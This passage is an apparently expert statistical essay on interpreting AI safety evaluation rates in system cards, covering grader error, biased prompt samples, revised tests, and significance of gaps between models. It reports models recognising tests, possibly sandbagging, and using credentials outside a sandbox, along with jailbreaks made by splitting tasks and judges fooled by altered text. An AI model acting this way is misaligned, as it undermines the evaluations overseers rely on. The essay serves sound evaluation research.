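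The same scoring also works for harmful requests. In the rewording experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro responded safely to 85.1% of requests in their original wording but to only 72.2% in all five wordings. The stricter figure is more relevant if people who get a refusal are likely to rephrase and try again.

### Two models that fail 1% of the time

Two models can both give unsafe responses 1% of the time but differ in which prompts cause them. In one model, every prompt has a 1% chance of an unsafe response on each run. In the other, 1% of prompts always get an unsafe response and the rest never do. Running each of 1,000 prompts once would produce about ten failures in either model, so a single run per prompt cannot distinguish them.

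The two models differ when a prompt is repeated. In the first, a given prompt has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of staying safe through 100 independent tries, so the chance of at least one failure is 63%. In the second, the chance of at least one failure remains 1%. The middle row below shows a model between these extremes, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5 and failure chances drawn from a beta distribution.

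| How the failures are spread | Chance that a prompt fails at least once: 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Prompts differ, intraclass correlation 0.5 | 1% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| 1% of prompts always fail | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Which model is safer depends on the user. Someone who keeps resending the same request for help with one harmful task will probably succeed with the first model and almost certainly fail with the second. But once people find a prompt that always works on the second model, they can share it. The second model is also easier to repair, because targeted fixes are possible only when failures occur on a fixed set of tasks, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out about AI agents.

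Larsen's small models were closer to the second kind. Of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, only 454 (13%) produced any full compliance in twenty responses. Among those 454, the median number of tries needed to get a compliant answer was two, so the model complied about half the time or more on half of them. Compliance across all the combinations must therefore have averaged at least 3%. If every combination had shared the same 3% chance, nearly half of them, rather than 13%, would have produced a compliant answer in twenty tries.

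The prompts that produce harmful responses differ from model to model. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 1,535 of 41,944 responses from a range of models were harmful, and most prompts that produced a harmful response did so with only a few models. A list of prompts that produce harmful responses from one model is therefore an incomplete guide to which prompts will do so with another.

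Models with similar first-run results can also differ in consistency. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave 25 solvable problems to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol three times each. The confidence intervals for their first runs overlapped, but Astra solved all 25 problems every time, while Sol solved only 16 in all three runs.

A developer can tell the two imaginary models apart by rerunning only the prompts that failed. Running each of the ten failed prompts ten more times would add just 100 runs to the original 1,000. The first model would fail about once in those 100 runs, and the second would fail every time. This method would miss prompts that fail occasionally but happened to pass the first time, which in the first model includes all of the other 990.

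## Which errors stay the same however large the sample?

Suppose that a strict grader or an unusual set of prompts pushes a harmless response rate 0.3 percentage points away from the truth. More trials will narrow the interval around the observed rate, but its centre will still be in the wrong place. Statisticians call a lasting error of this kind bias, and they combine it with chance error in the mean squared error:

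mean squared error = bias² + p(1 − p)/n

Only the last term contains n. For a rate near Opus 5's 96.34%, a bias of 0.3 points is larger than the chance error once the test has more than about 3,900 trials. With that bias, the 95% interval contains the true rate less often as the test grows.

| Trials | Printed margin | How often the interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ± 1.16 | 92% |
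| 10,000 | ± 0.37 | 64% |
| 53,000 | ± 0.16 | 4% |

### How grading mistakes change the rate

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. It can pass an unsafe response, or it can flag a safe one. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of safe responses that it passes. If u is the true unsafe rate, the flagged responses consist of the unsafe ones that the grader catches and the safe ones that it flags by mistake:

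observed unsafe rate = sensitivity × u + (1 − specificity) × (1 − u)

Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity scores 50,000 responses, of which 0.5% are truly unsafe. It correctly flags 200 of the 250 unsafe responses and wrongly flags 1% of the 49,750 safe ones, or about 498. The 698 flags give an observed rate of 1.4%, and about 71% of them are on safe responses. The binomial margin is ± 0.10 points, so the interval runs from about 1.3% to 1.5%, far above the true rate of 0.5%.

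The next table repeats the calculation for other true rates and for a grader with 99.9% specificity. Sensitivity stays at 80% and the number of responses at 50,000.

| True unsafe rate | Observed rate, specificity 99% | Observed rate, specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.08% (± 0.09) | 0.18% (± 0.04) |
| 0.5% | 1.40% (± 0.10) | 0.50% (± 0.06) |
| 2% | 2.58% (± 0.14) | 1.70% (± 0.11) |
| 10% | 8.90% (± 0.25) | 8.09% (± 0.24) |

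Only one of the eight intervals contains the true rate, and only because the grader happens to miss 50 unsafe responses and wrongly flag about 50 safe ones. These errors cancel when the true rate equals (1 − specificity)/[(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)], which is 4.8% with a specificity of 99%. The grader makes the model look less safe than it is when the true rate is below that value, and safer when it is above.

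When failures are rare, a grader's random mistakes don't cancel in the average, although label changes between runs mostly do. Suppose a grader mislabels 1% of safe responses and 1% of unsafe ones. If the true unsafe rate is 0.5%, there are 199 safe responses for every unsafe one, so nearly all the mistakes are safe responses labeled unsafe, and the observed rate is about 1.5%.

The share of responses wrongly flagged cannot exceed the published rate. On claude.ai, the grader flagged 0.47% of Fable 5.1's responses, so at most 0.47% were wrongly flagged. The rate gives no comparable limit on missed failures. To find those, someone has to read responses the grader passed. A tester who has measured both kinds of mistake on a sample can then correct the rate for them.

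Measurements of graders suggest that their mistakes can be large. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested language models and classifiers commonly used to judge safety. Changing only the style of the responses in a dataset raised a judge's false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points. For a model with a true unsafe rate of 5%, a drop in sensitivity of that size would lower the observed rate by 1.2 percentage points. Some judges labeled every harmful response as safe after the researchers altered the text to deceive them.

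The grader's instructions can affect the measured rate as much as the choice of grader. The twelve versions of the instructions in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* gave DeepSeek V3 rates up to 24 percentage points apart, so at least one version missed the true rate by 12 points or more.

The true harmless response rate depends on how harm is defined, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Anthropic grades harmful requests conservatively because it wants to see a larger variety of potential failures, which makes sense for a developer looking for things to fix. As a result, the 5.33% of responses flagged for Fable 5.1 on the API is probably higher than the share most readers would call harmful. If a more lenient expert reversed a quarter of those flags, the harmless response rate would rise by 1.3 points, nearly twice the printed margin of 0.73.

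### The big data paradox

The choice of prompts can bias a rate even if the grader makes no mistakes. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much damage selection does in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018). For a sample from a finite population, the error of the sample average is exactly:

error = r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of whatever the researchers measure. The term r is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and the measured value. In a random sample, r differs from zero only by chance. Its typical size is 1/√N for a population of N, which gives the ordinary standard error when put into the formula. When people choose whether to take part, r can stay at some other value as the sample grows.

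Even a tiny r can cause a large error when the population is large. Meng used a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election to estimate an r of about −0.005 for Trump's supporters, who were slightly less likely than others to report their choice. With answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, the formula gives an error of about 2.5 percentage points, while the binomial margin would be 0.06 points. A random sample of about 400 people would have been as accurate.

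Meng calls this the big data paradox, in which people fool themselves more confidently the more data they have. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official records of how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One survey, which recruited through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week, enough for a binomial margin of about 0.2 points, but in May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks was 14 points too high. The third survey had only about 1,000 responses a week, but its organisers took much more care over who was in the panel, and its estimates were reliable. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the 250,000 responses could be worth no more than a random sample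 of ten.

The same arithmetic applies to prompts. Suppose people send a model ten million harmful requests a year, its true harmless response rate is 96.34%, and a tester collects 50,000 of the requests, slightly favouring the difficult ones. If r has a magnitude of 0.005, the observed rate would be 1.3 points too low, about eight times the 0.16-point margin of error. The 50,000 prompts would estimate the rate about as accurately as 200 random ones. Nobody can calculate r for prompts that experts write themselves, because the experts do not draw them from a list of real requests.

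Sometimes the direction of the error is clear. OpenAI fills some of its test sets with difficult cases and warns that the error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic, so those rates overstate how often the model fails in everyday use.

Blunt requests may cause an error in the opposite direction. In the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described its prompts as simple and clearly against its rules. One example asks how to develop ransomware that can spread through a corporate network. A determined attacker can ask less openly. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, sent more than 6,500 requests. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective, but in ten sessions the testers got useful material by splitting the task into pieces that looked defensive or educational. In four of those sessions they produced a working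 exploit, though only with help from a second, weaker model.

The people doing the testing can be unrepresentative too. Before the release of Fable 5, outside testers made about 100,000 attempts to get past similar safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8, in a public competition with rewards. Only two jailbreaks succeeded. Treating the attempts as independent trials would give a success rate of 0.002%, with a Wilson interval from 0.0005% to 0.007%. But Anthropic points out in the June 2026 card that the participants had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and could not return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could do so, and got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cybersecurity tasks. That 5% is a share of tasks, not attempts, and some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. Still, another 100,000 attempts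 under the competition's limits would have revealed little about attackers without those limits.

### The same model on a changed test

Developers also revise their tests between system cards. Anthropic usually lists older models beside the new one, so a reader can see how far the same model's rate has moved from one card to another. The table compares harmless response rates, with shifts in percentage points.

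| Model and setting | Earlier card | Later card | Shift | Shift divided by larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, overall | 98.43% (± 0.30%), May 2025 | 97.27% (± 0.43%), August 2025 | −1.16 | 2.7 |
| Fable 5, API | 96.94% (± 0.21%), June 2026 | 96.94% (± 0.21%), September 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| Fable 5, claude.ai | 98.51% (± 0.14%), June 2026 | 99.54% (± 0.07%), September 2026 | +1.03 | 7.4 |
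| Mythos 5, API | 97.09% (± 0.20%), June 2026 | 97.09% (± 0.20%), September 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 5, API | 96.34% (± 0.16%), July 2026 | 96.34% (± 0.16%), September 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 5, claude.ai | 98.54% (± 0.14%), July 2026 | 98.54% (± 0.14%), September 2026 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic changed at least three things between its May and August tests of Opus 4. The May test used several languages. According to the *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, the August test used only English, covered additional policy areas and replaced a small subset of the prompts. Opus 4's failure rate rose from 1.57% to 2.73%, and there is no way to tell how much each change contributed. On the August test, Opus 4.1's pass rate was 98.76%, an improvement of 1.49 percentage points over Opus 4. Comparing that rate with Opus 4's May result would show an improvement of only 0.33 points.

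The May margin of ± 0.30 is wider than the binomial formula gives for the tens of thousands of test prompts per model that Anthropic reported. It corresponds to about 6,600 independent trials, while 20,000 would give ± 0.17. Anthropic may therefore have allowed for some dependence between prompts in 2025. Even so, the margin is only about a quarter of the later shift.

Fable 5's failure rate on claude.ai fell from 1.49% to 0.46% after Anthropic published the July card, but the definition of the row seems to have changed as well. In June, Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its classifiers and the mechanism that passes some flagged requests to Opus 4.8 turned on. It called the result a snapshot because it updates system prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from its models. In September, it left out the live product's extra safeguards. A new system prompt, new test prompts or a new grader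 could also have moved the rate, and Anthropic's general remark about routine evaluation updates doesn't identify the cause.

Anthropic most likely copied the older results into the new card, so the zeros in the table are probably not evidence of a stable test. If Anthropic had drawn a new sample of 53,000 responses from Opus 5, the rate would have matched to the second decimal place only about 3% or 4% of the time. A rerun on the same prompts would match more often, but would be unlikely to match in every one of these rows at once. If the results were copied, the unchanged rows describe the old version of the test and cannot show how the updates would have affected those models' results.

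The score of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, seems to have moved further. It was 97.84% in the model's own card in April 2026, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of that card's appendix. In the June card, the model's API score is 95.86% (± 0.24%). That drop of about 2 points nearly doubles the failure rate. Between the two cards, Anthropic updated its prompts on violence to focus less on persuasive rhetoric and more on planning, such as choosing weapons and avoiding detection. It also standardised how it combines results with and without thinking. The summary doesn't specify the settings behind the April figure, so a difference in settings may explain part of the drop.

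Equipment can introduce an unintended bias. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. In June, Anthropic discovered that earlier runs had used whichever type of processor was available, and that the measured speed-up depended on the type. It repeated the test on one fixed configuration, with roughly 30 trials per model. Mythos Preview's speed-up rose from 42 times to 61 times, while the result for Claude Opus 4.5 barely changed. Mythos 5's speed-up of 70 times was a 14% improvement on Mythos Preview's corrected figure, but would have looked like a 64% improvement on the old one. More trials on the old mixture of processors would have made the average more precise without removing the bias.

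Rerunning a revised test on older models, as Anthropic did here, keeps the revision from distorting comparisons between models. In September it did the same with its automated attacks on cybersecurity safeguards. It removed two tasks, added seven and switched to a newer grader for one of its checks, then reran the test on Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It also settled on eight runs per model, partly to narrow the error bars. The extra runs make the result more precise for whichever tasks are in the set.

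### When the model suspects a test

Even a test with representative prompts and a perfect grader can give the wrong rate if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

Suppose a model recognises a share a of the tests, and let u₁ be its unsafe rate in those and u₀ its unsafe rate in the others. Then:

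unsafe rate in the test = a × u₁ + (1 − a) × u₀

In real use, where there is no test to recognise, u₀ is the more relevant rate. If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, an unsafe rate of 1% in the test corresponds to a u₀ of 1.75% when a is 43%, and 25% when a is 96%. These are worst cases, since u₁ could equal u₀, or exceed it if a model misbehaves more when it thinks nothing is real. None of a, u₀ and u₁ depends on the number of trials.

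The two values of a come from recent tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports on the government institute's pre-release tests of models. In one test, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This is a weak form of awareness, and a model can consider the possibility without changing its behavior.

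The 43% figure has a stricter definition. In Anthropic's automated audits, a separate investigator uses tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these numbers and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour. The objection seems fair, because without an estimate of u₁ and u₀ a reader cannot correct the test rate for possible bias.

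Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the model's frequent suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In the same release, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios. The binomial margin would be about 0.8 points, but it doesn't account for any effect of the model's suspicion. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report raises the possibility that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe and could deliberately underperform on some of them.

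Researchers can try to make the tests harder to recognise. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used real sandboxes and its own code in some audits, and also adjusted the model to treat scenarios as more realistic. It concluded in June that test awareness was unlikely to have significantly undermined its overall assessment, but expected the problem to grow. Researchers can also present the same requests with and without signs of a test and compare the rates, which would directly estimate the difference between u₁ and u₀. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* reports a borderline result from a version of this comparison.

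Most of this evidence comes from audits and agentic tasks, so it doesn't show how much awareness affects the 96.34% rate for single harmful requests. A short, blunt question about ransomware might look like a test or a real request from a careless criminal.

Developers could check a test rate against the model's behaviour after release, but only if they notice unsafe behaviour when it happens. They commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The AI Security Institute defines monitorability as the extent to which such monitors can catch a system, and finds that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. If monitors miss more of the unsafe behaviour, the rate observed in use will also be too low, just as a test rate is too low when the grader has poor sensitivity.

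## When does a gap between two models in a table mean something?

If a grader wrongly flags 1% of every model's safe responses, it lowers all the rates in a table but hardly changes the gaps between them. A comparison can therefore be sound even when neither rate is accurate. But a gap has its own margin of error from chance, which differs from the margin on either rate.

### The standard error of a difference

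Chance errors in either rate can widen or narrow the gap. If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

standard error of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The 95% half-widths combine in the same way. If both models have a half-width of h, the margin for the gap is 1.41h.

If two models' 95% intervals each have half-width h, the gap between their rates is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold once it exceeds about 1.41h. Many readers instead check whether the intervals overlap. Because the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 2h, this check misses significant differences between 1.41h and 2h. When the intervals just touch, the p-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal) is about 0.006, as Arawjo (2026) notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*.

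In the September card, for example, Claude Fable 5 scored 96.94% (± 0.21%) on the API and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.67% (± 0.15%). The intervals overlap between 96.73% and 96.82%, but the gap is 0.27 points and its margin of error is 0.26, so the difference is barely significant. Rounding in the printed figures could change that result.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives two shortcuts for comparing models. The p-value for their difference is below 0.05 if their 95% intervals don't overlap, and above 0.05 if one interval contains the other model's estimate. Otherwise, the p-value has to be calculated. In simulations reported in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking for overlap best matched a test at the 5% level when the intervals were 84% intervals.

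With bars that show one standard error, the overlap check errs in the other direction. When two such bars just touch, the difference between the models has a p-value of about 0.16, so a visible space between the bars is weak evidence that the models differ. Arawjo finds that AI companies' charts usually show standard errors, often without labeling them.

### Fable 5.1 and Opus 5

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1's harmless response rate is 1.67 points lower than Opus 5's. The margin for the gap is √(0.73² + 0.16²), or 0.75 points, so the interval runs from 0.92 to 2.42 points. If the models were equally safe on this test, a gap this large would occur about once in 80,000 tests. The gap would still be significant if the correct margins were twice the printed ones.

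Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, but the gap doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is less safe in general. Anthropic traces most of it to illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. If the 16 policy areas have equal weight, Fable 5.1's rate in an area that accounts for more than half of the gap must be at least 13 points below Opus 5's. The two models may hardly differ in many of the other areas.

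The size of the overall gap also depends on the mix of prompts. If prompts about illegal substances contribute 1 point of the 1.67-point gap, removing half of them would shrink the gap to about 1.2 points without any change in either model.

On claude.ai the order is reversed. Fable 5.1 scores 99.53% and Opus 5 scores 98.54%, a gap of 0.99 points with a margin of 0.16, so Fable 5.1 fails about a third as often. Together, the two columns support the narrower claim that Fable 5.1 without a system prompt more often gives details that the grader flags, mainly about drugs.

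*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong review of the card, describes the model's everyday safety as "a little worse on single turn actions, but is basically fine". It also lists much larger falls in longer conversations. On the API, the rate of appropriate responses fell from 94% for Fable 5 to 73% for Fable 5.1 on biological weapons, and from 96% to 73% on tracking and surveillance.

An average can hide a change in one category. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small open model on subtly harmful medical advice and looked for side effects. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't move, but the share of aligned answers on self-interest (whether the model declines resources or influence it doesn't need) fell by about 18 points. When Kaplan wrote new questions on self-interest,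 the share fell by 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick out a category because its first result was large, so a gap that stands out in one policy area of a table may also be smaller on a retest.

### Comparing answers to the same prompts

The formula for independent errors ignores useful information when both models respond to the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for almost every model, and a test that happens to include many of them lowers both rates together. Miller recommends subtracting the two scores on each prompt first, which removes this shared difficulty. With dᵢ as the difference on prompt i:

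paired standard error = √(variance of dᵢ / n)

Suppose two models respond to the same 10,000 prompts with these results.

| | Second model safe | Second model fails |
|---|---|---|
| First model safe | 9,560 | 140 |
| First model fails | 100 | 200 |

The first model fails on 300 prompts (3.0%) and the second on 340 (3.4%), a gap of 0.40 points. The unpaired formula gives a margin of ± 0.49, so the interval includes zero. In the paired calculation, dᵢ is zero for the 9,760 prompts on which the models agree, and 1 or −1 for the other 240. The variance of dᵢ is 0.0240 − 0.0040², or about 0.0240. Dividing by 10,000, taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives ± 0.30. The paired interval runs from 0.10 to 0.70 points, so the difference is significant.

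McNemar's test (1947) gives the same result using only the 240 disagreements. If the models were equally safe, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least as uneven as 140 to 100 would occur about 1% of the time.

Pairing helps more when the models tend to fail on the same prompts. If r is the correlation between their scores and the models have similar rates, pairing multiplies the variance of the gap by about 1 − r. In the example r is 0.61, so the variance falls by about 61%. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed to detect their gaps by a median factor of 2.15.

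A larger gap can still be harder to distinguish from chance. In an example from Kotawala, two open models, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 shared questions. The p-value was 0.049 by one version of McNemar's test and 0.054 by another. Judging from these figures, one model was right and the other wrong on about 550 questions, more than twice as many as in the example above, so the gap was subject to more chance variation.

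Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the paired standard error of a gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Readers who have only the printed margins can use this as a rule of thumb, but it comes from tests of correctness and may not hold for refusals. Wang also explains that one margin per model cannot serve every comparison, because the gap between two near-copies of a model has a much smaller chance error than the gap between either copy and an unrelated model.

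Nobody outside Anthropic can do the paired calculation for the harmful-request table, because it requires each model's result on each prompt. If Anthropic copied the older rows from earlier cards, some of the prompts may differ between models. Where prompts come in groups, such as translations, the differences also need Miller's clustered formula.

### The best score in bold

In the harmful-request table, Anthropic bolds the highest rate in each column and underlines the second highest. On claude.ai, these are Fable 5 at 99.54% and Fable 5.1 at 99.53%. The gap of 0.01 points has an unpaired margin of 0.11 points and amounts to about three responses in a test of 28,000. If the models were equally safe, their measured rates would still differ by at least 0.01 points about 85% of the time. The test cannot detect the difference that the bold type marks between these two models, though it does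 separate both from Sonnet 5, at 99.20%.

In the child safety table, three models scored 100% on the API and Fable 5.1 scored 99.90% (± 0.15%), which probably means two failures in about 1,900 trials. If two equally safe models had the same number of trials and two failures in total, both failures would come from the same model half the time.

Readers of a table also tend to make many comparisons at once. Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, so the chance of at least one false difference grows with the number of comparisons. Four models form six pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and found at least one false difference 19% of the time. Six independent comparisons would give 26%, but false differences tend to occur together in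 pairs that share a model.

The simplest correction for multiple comparisons is Bonferroni, which divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same guarantee. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Mandujano Reyes applied both methods to pairwise comparisons of six small open models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards.

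The five models in the API column form ten pairs. Nine of the gaps are significant by the unpaired formula, and eight remain significant after either correction. The ninth, between Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, has a p-value of about 0.04. The gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 would remain significant after a correction for a thousand comparisons. A reader who compared two models in each of the 16 policy areas in each of the seven languages would make 112 comparisons, and should expect five or six false alarms if the models were identical.

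On leaderboards of ability, the share of gaps between neighbouring models that survive such corrections varies widely. For nine models on 14,042 exam questions, *evalci* reports that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after Holm's correction for all 36 pairs. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) used paired differences on about 160 tasks and found that 34 of 36 gaps survived, with both exceptions between neighbours. It used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results rather than the chance of having any. On the coding leaderboard of Zhou and colleagues, only 3 of 15 neighbouring pairs were resolved.

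### Clear gaps and important gaps

A large enough test can detect a difference too small to act on. With a million independent trials per model, even a gap of 0.06 percentage points would be statistically significant. Sonnet 5 scored 0.33 points higher than Opus 5 on the API, with a margin of 0.22, a difference of about three flagged responses per thousand harmful requests. Anthropic's claude.ai configuration raised each model's rate by more than 2 points, so a developer worried about such requests would probably gain more from a good system prompt than from switching between these two models.

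Small gaps matter more when failures are rare. A fall in the harmless response rate from 99.9% to 99.8% doubles the failures, from 1,000 to 2,000 per million harmful requests. If every attempt has the same chance of success, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once at the first rate and an 86% chance at the second. How much this matters depends on the harm, since the rate counts a response about injection safety the same as one about a biological weapon.

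A difference between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2% is hard to detect. A tester needs about 23,500 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of finding it with an unpaired test at the 5% level. With 1,000 prompts each, the expected result is one failure against two, which is too few to tell the models apart.

A gap that isn't significant therefore doesn't show that two models are equally safe. In staged conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 scored 60% and Mythos 5 scored 54%, each with a margin of 14 points, and Anthropic calls their overall performance in this area comparable. To check how much the two models could differ, Kaplan's method takes the 90% interval for the gap, from about 11 points worse to 23 points better for Fable 5.1, and reports the smallest range centered on zero that contains it, which is ±23 points. Kaplan also gives the smallest gap a test would detect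 80% of the time as 2.8 standard errors, or 28 points for these conversations.

### When attack success rates are comparable

Everything so far assumes that the two rates measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine this assumption for attack success rates, which give the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieves. They say two rates can be compared only if it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

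Studies often break the first condition by counting successes differently. One study reported that its own jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for a rival method called GCG. But it used the most promising of 392 responses to each request for its own jailbreak, and a single response for GCG. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study had reached 88%, although with a different grader.

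The counting rule also matters in the September card's browser test, where attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts but 9.1% of scenarios. According to the LessWrong review, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were against older models that had taken over from Fable 5.1 after its safeguards intervened. The 2.64% therefore describes Fable 5.1 together with its safeguards and fallback models, and is not directly comparable with the rate for a model that has no such fallback.

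The second condition can fail because of the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten requests about political activities that the study with 17 jailbreaks had treated as forbidden. They judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. A high success rate on such requests may only show that a model answers permitted questions.

A gap can also come from the grader, even when the grader is equally accurate for both models. In an example from the paper, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the grader judges 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These rates are consistent with a grader that catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second system.

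Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel in a comparison if they are the same for both models. This is more plausible for two versions of one model than for models that respond in different styles. If Opus 5 added practical safety details less often than Fable 5.1 when refusing drug requests, part of the 1.67-point gap could come from how the grader scores those details. To find out how much, Anthropic would have to measure the grader's errors separately for each model.

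## Why is variation across prompts and runs so often left out?

Readers need at least the number of prompts and the number of runs per prompt to judge whether a gap between two models could be due to chance. Developers often publish neither, and they rarely explain how they calculated the margins of error they do report. A few of the reasons are on record, but readers have to infer the rest from what the companies publish.

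### What developers and outside testers publish

OpenAI (2025) reports refusal results in the o3-mini system card as bare scores between 0 and 1. On the standard set of harmful requests, o3-mini and both comparison models score 1. A score of 1 could mean as many as one unsafe response in every 200 if OpenAI rounds to two decimals. On a harder set, o1-mini scores 0.93 and o3-mini 0.90. Taken at face value, that gap is significant by the unpaired formula only if each model answered at least about 660 prompts, and the card doesn't give the number of prompts.

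OpenAI reported 95% margins of error when people compared responses from o3-mini and GPT-4o side by side. o3-mini won on safety 73.3% (± 4.0%) of the time when red teamers, who try to provoke unsafe behaviour, judged their own conversations, and 83.1% (± 1.4%) of the time when their peers judged. Changing the judges moved the result by almost ten points, and neither margin includes that variation.

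OpenAI warns in both its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its evaluations are "subject to some variation", but doesn't say how much. It gives refusal rates with 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, but doesn't explain beside the table how it computed the intervals.

Elsewhere in the Astra card, OpenAI draws conclusions from percentages alone. In simulated workplace tasks, Astra caused a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised transaction, 3.4% of the time. With a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate was 3.0%, which OpenAI describes as a further reduction. By the unpaired formula, a gap that small is significant only with about 15,000 trials in each condition. The rate for one component, data exfiltration, rose from 4.3% to 4.5%.

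Anthropic prints margins of error beside most of its harmful-request results but omits them from most of its agent tests. In the September test of malicious coding requests, which ran 61 prompts ten times each, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. Anthropic notes in the caption that it ignored the margin of error when choosing which results to bold. The margin for this 6.7-point gap would be 3.8 points if all the runs were independent, and 11.9 points if runs of the same prompt always agreed. Without counting any gain from pairing the two models' results by prompt, the gap is statistically significant only if the intraclass correlation is below about 0.24. Readers can't calculate that correlation, though Anthropic could do so from its ten runs per prompt.

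The stated counts may not be the real denominator. Anthropic described the same test with the same counts in July, when Opus 5's refusal rate was 89.00%. All eight percentages in the September table are possible with 610 equally weighted runs, but none of the eight in the July table are. Some of the July runs were probably missing or weighted differently.

Another September test measures how well a model can run a covert influence campaign on simulated social media. Anthropic ran each of its two scenarios eight times at each of three difficulty levels, using a version of the model with less safety training. At the highest level, the median scores for Mythos 5.1 were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't report the spread of the eight scores behind each median. The result mattered because it fell in the range associated with one of the company's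 risk thresholds. Anthropic called it inconclusive because scores were close to the test's maximum and the people being manipulated were simulated, but didn't cite variation between runs as a reason.

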